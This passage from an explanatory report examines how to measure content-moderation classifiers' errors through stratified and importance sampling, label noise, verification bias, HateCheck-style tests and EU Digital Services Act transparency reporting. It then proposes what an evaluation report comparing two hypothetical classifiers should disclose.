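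A standard measure of this problem is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 26, so the 405 violations provide about as much information as 26 drawn at random. The 0.6% limit for 500 violations without a miss therefore holds only if those 500 are representative of all clear violations, including those that every model scores as harmless.

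Pinterest has used a more flexible version of this method daily for over a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it works. Instead of using fixed strata, Pinterest gives each item a chance of selection proportional to:

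views × (risk score^γ + ε)

The exponent γ sets how strongly the sample favours risky items, and the small constant ε ensures that even items with very low scores can be drawn. With γ = 1, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. In a simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, but raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at 1. The interval widens when the sample favours risky items too strongly because the few violations drawn from less risky items then have very large weights.

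A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the weights correct for the score's oversampling of some items. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated score much less informative, the interval widened by 63% but the average estimate hardly changed. Wei and colleagues make the same point about strata built from a bad classifier.

Wei and colleagues estimated how many personal attacks remained visible in six Reddit communities. After labelling 50 comments in each of eight strata, they calculated that stratified sampling would need 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling to get within 20% of the true share. If only one post in 1,000 were a violation, a random sample would need about 96,000 labels for the same accuracy, and a 42% reduction would still leave about 56,000.

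*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, Amazon, 2026) combines stratification with importance sampling by favouring likely errors within each stratum. On six datasets, 100 labels chosen this way were worth about 140 to 900 chosen at random. The largest gain came on handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong only 1% of the time. The combination sometimes did worse than favouring likely errors without strata. The experiments measured overall error rates, so they don't show how many labels the method would save when estimating misses within one rare stratum.

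### Labels that mislead

Labelling mistakes matter more when weights are large. If an annotator wrongly marks one post from the clearly harmless stratum as a violation, and the classifier left it up, the estimate gains 192 missed violations that don't exist. A actually misses 510. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violations and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content, about half of the violations it reports are false. A standard correction uses the labeller's recall r and false positive rate f:

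true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

With a recall of 90%, the labeller in this example would measure 0.19%, and the formula would recover the true 0.1%. The platform has to estimate r and f from a separate set of carefully checked items. When violations are rare, a small error in f can make the corrected estimate badly wrong.

Pinterest labels content with a language model and sends the violations that most influence the estimate to experts. Tonneau and colleagues hid four known positives in every batch of 2,500 tweets and returned the whole batch if an annotator missed one. One of the researchers also reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had marked as hateful. This kind of review removes false detections but can't recover violations that every annotator missed.

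According to Dobi and colleagues, experts usually judge the labeller's false detections to be borderline, and rarely harmless. A single label per post or a majority vote hides this. In *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of tweets from the same day, the three annotators disagreed on 6.6% of tweets, while only 0.7% were hateful, under a broader definition that included political hatred. Split votes were therefore about nine times as common as hateful tweets, although many of the splits were probably over whether a tweet was merely offensive.

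Even a full record of annotators' votes identifies borderline posts imperfectly. If 60% of potential annotators would call a post a violation, three randomly chosen annotators will all agree 28% of the time, and five will all agree 9% of the time. The platform should still keep every label so that it can later redefine "borderline" or estimate annotators' stable opinions by disagreement deconvolution. In medicine, *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* similarly keeps "suspect" results of a breast cancer test as a separate category rather than counting them as positive or negative.

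### Checking only what the classifier flagged

A platform that checks only the posts it removed can estimate precision but learns nothing about the violations it missed. Also checking posts that users reported may be more misleading, because it produces a figure that looks like recall but leaves out the missed violations nobody reported. Classifier A correctly removes 1,490 violations a day and misses 510. If users report 100 of the missed ones and the platform checks only removals and reports, A's recall appears to be 94% instead of 74.5%.

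Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an example in which 500 people have a cancer scan but only some have a biopsy.

| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%, and cleared 35 of 60 healthy people, a specificity of 58%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans had a biopsy, so each of the five cancers found in that group represents ten cancers. Reweighting gives a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 91%.

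The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on those five cancers. It would have been 87% if biopsies had found only one cancer in the 40 people with normal scans. As the paper's title states, such corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives.

The correction also assumes that, among people with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy resemble those who didn't. This assumption often fails because doctors may order a biopsy after a normal scan when a patient has worrying symptoms. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) proposes newer methods, but they belong to a family that needs a similar assumption. A platform can avoid this problem by choosing unflagged posts to check at random, with known probabilities, so it doesn't have to guess why someone checked a post.

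Verification bias used to be common in published research. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

### Strata from the classifier under test

A classifier's own scores are fine for choosing which posts to label, as long as the weights correct for that selection, but not for defining which posts are borderline. If "borderline" means a score between 0.3 and 0.7, an ambiguous joke that scores 0.02 is counted as clear-cut, along with a death threat that has the same score and does belong in that group. Another classifier would put different posts in each group, so the two classifiers' error rates by group wouldn't be comparable.

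Confident mistakes are also hard to find if the platform searches mainly where the classifier is unsure. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, unlike the five networks that all misclassified the same skin images. User reports and a random sample of posts with very low scores don't depend on what either model has learned.

### Chance findings in small groups

A platform may also want to compare miss rates across languages, communities and types of violation. Suppose the classifier's true miss rate is 10% in each of 40 groups, and the platform checks a random sample of 20 violations from each. By chance, about five samples will contain no misses, and one or two will have a miss rate of 25% or more. Anyone who looked only at these extremes would wrongly conclude that the classifier protects some groups much better than others.

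Running 40 independent tests, one per group, at the usual 5% significance level gives an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, but this makes real differences harder to detect. For a group with no misses among 20 violations, the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 13.9% to 28%.

A better approach is to decide in advance which few groups matter most and label enough posts in each. The platform can still check the other groups for suspicious results, then draw a new sample from any group that stands out, since its original result stood out partly by luck. Failing to find a difference between small groups also doesn't show that they fare equally well.

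### Test sets built for particular mistakes

Another way to study rare errors is to write the test cases instead of searching for them. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,728 short texts that test 29 separate abilities, such as recognising a threat or distinguishing a hateful slur from a reclaimed one. They chose the abilities after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. When they tested Perspective in December 2020, it was right on 77% of the cases overall, but its accuracy varied widely between abilities.

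| Type of text | Hateful? | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threat against a group | Yes | 100% |
| Hate with spaces added between letters | Yes | 74% |
| Reclaimed slur | No | 28% |
| Quoting hate to denounce it | No | 16% |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | No | 4% |

Quotation remained difficult for later models. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) ran HateCheck on three language models, and they misclassified 77% to 94% of the texts that quote hate to denounce it. Researchers have since adapted the approach to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, *SEAHateCheck*, 2026) and to hateful memes (*FBHM*, 2026).

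These scores don't measure how often a classifier errs in use. HateCheck has about as many texts with added spaces as texts that quote hate speech to denounce it, regardless of how common each is on a real platform, and 69% of its cases are hateful. Reweighting can't fix this, because the researchers wrote the cases instead of sampling them from real traffic with known probabilities. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only the absence of a particular weakness. A bad result is more informative because it reveals a kind of mistake that the platform can look for in real posts.

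In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues compared classifiers on HateCheck, on academic datasets and on their own random sample of tweets. Average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random sample. This drop exaggerates how much worse the classifiers were on the random sample, because average precision depends on how common hate is. A random ranking would score about 69% on HateCheck and 0.7% on the random sample. Even so, no classifier had both precision and recall above 50% on the random sample.

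Contrast sets test the same kind of distinction with small edits to existing items. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) recommends that experts change a few words in items from an ordinary test set, typically so that the correct label changes too. As with the paired political prompts, evaluators can count how often a model gets both versions right. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), which applies this method to misogyny in mixed Hindi and English, explains why accuracy alone is not enough. For example, two models can each be 75% accurate on 100 pairs, even though one gets both versions right in 75 pairs and the other in only 50.

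Decision boundaries in this sense have little to do with borderline cases, because people agree about both versions even though the wording is close. They also agree about XSTest's harmless question on killing a Python process. Röttger and colleagues left out humour because the people they interviewed disagreed about when it is hateful. They also dropped 22 texts on which fewer than four of five annotators agreed with the intended label, along with every other text from the same templates. Ng and colleagues kept only texts with unanimous labels and no quality problems, which removed 17% of those they had annotated. A classifier could therefore pass all of these tests and still do badly on the posts that divide moderators.

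## What should an evaluation report contain?

Platforms in the EU already have to publish error rates for their automated moderation, and makers of high-risk AI systems will soon have to declare how accurate their products are. As the rules stand, the makers of classifiers A and B could meet both requirements without revealing any difference between the classifiers.

### The Digital Services Act's template

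Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must break down their accuracy figures by official language. Each platform chose its own format at first, but the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template, which these platforms first used for the second half of 2025. They must report the accuracy, precision and recall of each automated system, explain how they calculated the figures, and estimate how much of what users saw broke the rules. "Where possible", they should also describe how error rates vary between groups.

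The final template is better than an early draft, which asked only for an accuracy rate and an error rate. Wei and colleagues had argued that "accuracy" in the Act should mean precision and recall, because the two kinds of error affect different fundamental rights. Wrongful removals interfere with freedom of expression, while missed hate speech leaves people exposed to discrimination.

Wei and colleagues also pointed out that the Act doesn't specify whose judgement counts as correct or which content a platform should test its systems on. A platform could calculate recall over everything visible on its service or only over what users had reported. The template doesn't specify which to use either, and it confusingly calls for recall "for automatically removed content", which is always 100% when calculated on removed content alone.

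In the template, A and B would have the same accuracy (98.7%), precision (65.3%) and recall (74.5%). Their estimates of how much violating content users saw might differ, since borderline violations may attract more views than clear ones, but a reader couldn't tell why from the estimates. The template's instructions on accuracy don't call for confidence intervals, the severity of the errors or how often annotators disagreed.

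### What eight platforms reported

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act*, examined the first harmonised reports of the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. The table shows the overall figures they collected. The last column is a calculation from the other three. If accuracy, precision and recall all describe the same set of posts, they imply what share of those posts were violations:

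share of violations = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 63–86% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
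| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

According to YouTube's own figures, its automation missed more than 99.8% of violations in user content but was 98.9% accurate. A system that flagged nothing would have had almost the same accuracy. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100%, even though its systems missed almost half of the violations.

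TikTok and X look far better, but violations seem to make up most of the posts behind their figures. The companies may have tested mainly on posts that had already been flagged, in which case their high recall is weak evidence of how well they catch unflagged violations. On a test set like TikTok's, removing every post would have been about 96% accurate, which is higher than the 91.8% TikTok reported. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same posts, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 89%, and it reported less. The figures may be averages over different systems or countries.

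Figures for the same company can also differ widely between reports. Instagram's precision of 97% means that 3% of the automated removals were wrong. Meta's global figure for the third quarter of 2025 was 87%, or 13% wrong. Both could be right if the first covers automated decisions in the EU and the second covers all enforcement worldwide, but neither report gives enough detail to check whether that explains the fourfold difference in error rates.

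Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages. LinkedIn gave them for 22 and X for 7, though Trujillo and colleagues contradict themselves by also describing LinkedIn as reporting by country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of its content. Country is a poor substitute for language, since a figure for Belgium mixes Dutch, French and German and can't show whether a classifier works badly in one of them.

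In *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the European Commission said the new format made it possible to "easily compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms". Platforms must also send a statement of reasons for each decision to a public database, so the two sources should roughly agree, but Trujillo and colleagues found large differences between them. YouTube's report counted about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, excluding ads, while the database had 170,000. Snapchat reported about 3,000 actions on notices of illegal content, while the database had nearly 1.8 million. Such gaps could come from different readings of the rules as well as from mistakes, and it's impossible to tell from the data which source is more accurate. A second round of reports came out in August 2026, after the review.

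### The AI Act and the medical guidelines

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". The European Commission's *Article 15* page explains that their instructions for use must state that level and the metrics used to measure it. The Act doesn't prescribe a metric, but it directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Until those exist, providers have a lot of freedom to choose a metric that makes their system look good.

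The duty has also been delayed, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. An amendment that took effect in July moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, cites the late preparation of technical standards as one reason. Medical devices may also face lighter duties, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to move them to a different part of the Act, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports.

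Ordinary content moderation isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 15 probably wouldn't cover A or B. If they were diagnostic tools with the same error counts, both providers could declare an accuracy of 98.7%.

Two medical guidelines come closer to what is needed: STARD-AI (2025), a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and TRIPOD+AI (2024), a checklist for studies of prediction models. STARD-AI builds on an older checklist that asks researchers to justify the test's cut-off, give confidence intervals and explain how they handled indeterminate results. It also asks how severe the disease was in the patients who had it and what other conditions the rest had, so readers could tell if the comparison group was unrealistically easy. TRIPOD+AI asks for performance in key subgroups and, where the outcome is a matter of judgement, the qualifications of the people who judged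 it.

A study could follow either guideline and still hide the difference between A and B. Researchers usually choose subgroups by age, sex or ethnicity, and neither guideline requires them to report errors separately for clear-cut and borderline cases. But a researcher who defined key subgroups by difficulty would satisfy TRIPOD+AI and expose the difference.

### A report that separates A from B

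Platforms could publish better reports under the current rules. The European Commission encourages them to break their figures down further than the template requires and to attach a document explaining their methods.

An evaluation report should start with the population and the base rate, which is the share of posts that are violations. For A and B, the population is a day's traffic of 100,000 posts, of which 2% are violations and 3% are borderline. If a report omits the base rate, readers have to work it out from the other figures, as in the last column of the table of platforms. The report should also state whether its figures cover all visible posts or only those that users reported.

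The report should also describe how the posts were labeled. Suppose five trained annotators judged each sampled post against the platform's written policy, without seeing the classifier's decision, and a post counted as borderline if at least two of them disagreed with the majority. The report should give the share of posts on which they split and say who the annotators were, including which languages and communities they knew. Readers can then judge whether annotators disagreed about a borderline post despite understanding it or because they didn't understand it.

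A report should state the classifier's threshold and explain why the platform chose it. Under the EU template, platforms describe a system's parameters, which could include the threshold, but they don't have to explain their choice. Without that explanation, readers can't infer from the threshold how bad the platform considers a miss, because it may have chosen the threshold for a reason other than weighing harms, for example to limit the number of appeals.

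The table gives the rest for A and B. It assumes that annotators labelled 5,000 clearly harmless posts and 500 posts from each of the other strata, and that the platform sorted the posts correctly before sampling. The error rates come from the earlier example, and the figures for severe misses and the dialect are also invented. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
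|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless posts removed | 0.2% (0.1–0.4%) | 0.6% (0.4–0.9%) |
| Borderline harmless posts removed | 30% (26–34%) | 10% (8–13%) |
| Clear violations missed | 1% (0.4–2.3%) | 31% (27–35%) |
| Borderline violations missed | 50% (46–54%) | 20% (17–24%) |
| Severe misses among the sampled clear violations | 1 | 12 |
| Share of wrongful removals that hit speakers of one dialect, who write 2% of posts | 30% | 5% |
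| Errors per day, before and after human review | 1,302 → 870 | 1,302 → 1,480 |
| Total cost per day, before review | 7,192 ± 543 | 9,392 ± 921 |

Classifiers A and B no longer look alike. Their intervals don't overlap in any of the four strata, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the differences.

The total penalty for a classifier's errors depends on weights that the report has to state. Here, wrongly removing a clearly harmless post has a weight of 1 and wrongly removing a borderline one has a weight of 3. Missing a clear violation has a weight of 20 and missing a borderline one has a weight of 10. Removing nothing would give a total penalty of 30,000 a day, so both classifiers are well worth having at these weights. A has the lower total, and the report should give how far the weights would have to change before B did. If the weights for both kinds of miss were reduced in the same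 proportion, A would keep the lower total until the weight for missing a clear violation fell to 5.3. If only the weight for a borderline miss changed, B would have the lower total once that weight rose above about 17. A reader who thinks a threat is equally dangerous whether or not annotators agree about it would raise that weight to 20 and therefore choose B.

The dialect row could also change the decision. A lower total does little for a community that writes 2% of the posts and suffers 30% of the wrongful removals. The platform might still choose A, but it would know what to fix first and could report the figure again next time.

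The report should describe, not just count, each severe violation in the sample that every annotator recognised but the classifier missed. It should give the type of violation, how many people saw it, how long it stayed online and the likely cause. A's single severe miss might be a death threat in a language the classifier was barely trained on. If nine of B's twelve were threats in the same slang, they would probably share one fault that could be fixed. Each sampled violation represents two in a day's traffic, so the platform should expect about 24 such misses a day from B and 2 from A.

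The report should give the number of posts the system defers, their waiting time and the reviewers' error rate on them by stratum. The EU template lets platforms report the accuracy of human reviewers but doesn't require it. In this example, review helps A and harms B, but the classifier's error rate on the posts it still decides would not show this.

Finally, the report should list what has changed since the last one. Suppose the platform rewrites its policy so that 300 of the borderline violations that A missed are now allowed. A's recall rises from 74.5% to 87.6%, although its decisions are the same. The template requires platforms to explain changes to how they calculate their numbers. Scoring the same sample under the old and new policies would be more informative, because readers could tell whether the classifier had improved or the rule had become more lenient. Such a comparison would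 make it much easier to assess Meta's claim that its AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers.

### Are the costs too subjective to publish?

Stating the weights makes a platform's choice visible, though the platform could still pick weights that make its classifier look good. A platform that publishes only accuracy has also chosen weights, but without stating them. Error rates by stratum are a better safeguard, because a regulator or a users' group can apply its own weights to them. A platform that refuses to state any weights should still publish these rates.

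### Would the details help people evade the filter?

Publishing some details of a classifier's errors would help people evade it. For example, if a report reveals that the classifier misses insults written with spaces between the letters, readers can use that trick. Reporting that it misses 31% of clear violations doesn't show them how to get a post through. People who want to evade a filter can also learn a lot by posting variations and seeing which ones stay up, so keeping error rates secret probably protects the platform's reputation more than its users.

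Whether to publish a breakdown by language is a harder question. If a platform disclosed that it catches almost no hate speech in Maltese, some people might post more of it. But the targets of that abuse have a strong interest in knowing, and the EU already requires the largest platforms to publish accuracy by language.

When it describes severe misses, a platform could publish the type of violation and the harm immediately but withhold the wording until it has fixed the fault. Auditors and regulators should get the full version. The Digital Services Act already lets platforms remove details that would create security risks from public audit reports, as long as they send the complete reports to the authorities.

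### Small groups and false alarms

With 24 languages and four strata, a report would contain 96 error rates for each classifier, and a few would look alarming by chance. A newspaper might then report that the classifier missed 3 of 10 violations in one language. The 95% Wilson interval for that result runs from 11% to 60%, so the true miss rate could be ordinary or very high.

The report should give an uncertainty interval for every rate and say which comparisons the platform planned in advance. For groups with very few labels, the platform could pool several reporting periods or say that it doesn't know the rate. Leaving small groups out would be worse, because then nobody would ask for more labels. If the platform checked only ten posts in a language, it should report that too, so readers can see how much attention the language's speakers get.

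### Is it too expensive?

Wei and colleagues treat the burden of reporting as a legal issue, because too heavy a duty would disproportionately interfere with a company's freedom to conduct a business. With five annotators per post, the 6,500 posts behind the table for A and B would require 32,500 judgements. At a minute each, that is about 540 hours of work, or 13 to 14 weeks for one person. Repeating it in all 24 official languages would take about 13,000 hours. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators whose work doesn't depend on a particular language, so a company of that size would need just over two hours per moderator for each half-yearly report. The real figure would be higher, because sorting posts into strata is never perfect.

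A cruder check can take much less work. Wei and colleagues also used their 400 labels from each of six Reddit communities to estimate what share of personal attacks moderators had removed. The estimates are upper limits, because they had to assume that every removed comment was a personal attack, and they range from 10% in r/politics to 84% in r/legaladvice. Their confidence intervals look too narrow, since they also calculate that an estimate for r/politics accurate to within a fifth would need more than 1,000 labels. But the gap between 10% and 84% is large enough that it would remain clear with much wider intervals, and a single figure for the whole site would not show it.

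Small companies need lighter duties. The Digital Services Act exempts micro and small enterprises from its general reporting duty and requires the language breakdown only from the largest services. A medium-sized forum could reasonably report on one language, pool its borderline posts and concentrate its labeling on severe violations.

### Who decides what counts as borderline?

The most serious weakness of reporting by stratum is that a platform can hide failures by calling them borderline. For example, the company behind B could reclassify as borderline 300 of the 310 clear violations that B misses each day.

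| | B before | B after reclassifying 300 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clear violations missed | 310 of 1,000 (31%) | 10 of 700 (1.4%) |
| Borderline violations missed | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 500 of 1,300 (38%) |
| All violations missed | 510 of 2,000 (25.5%) | 510 of 2,000 (25.5%) |

B now looks much like A, although none of its decisions have changed. The overall miss rate stays the same, which is a good reason to keep publishing it alongside the breakdown. Readers can also detect the manoeuvre if they can compare the size of each stratum with its size in the previous report.

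To make this kind of relabelling harder, the platform should define "borderline" before the test and use the same sorted posts for every classifier it compares. It should also release the distribution of votes, so that others can change the cutoff for "borderline" and check whether the conclusion holds. If B's missed violations had drawn unanimous votes, readers could then see that they were not debatable.

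These rules help only if someone checks that the platform followed them. Zornetta (2026) notes that critics have long seen transparency reports as more public relations than accountability. Zornetta describes independent audits as one of the Digital Services Act's most significant innovations, because outsiders couldn't verify what platforms disclosed. The largest platforms must be audited at least once a year. An auditor could draw a few hundred posts from each stratum, have new annotators label them and compare the results with the published rates. The annotators should include people from the communities the posts are about, or they may find the same posts confusing as the platform's staff did.
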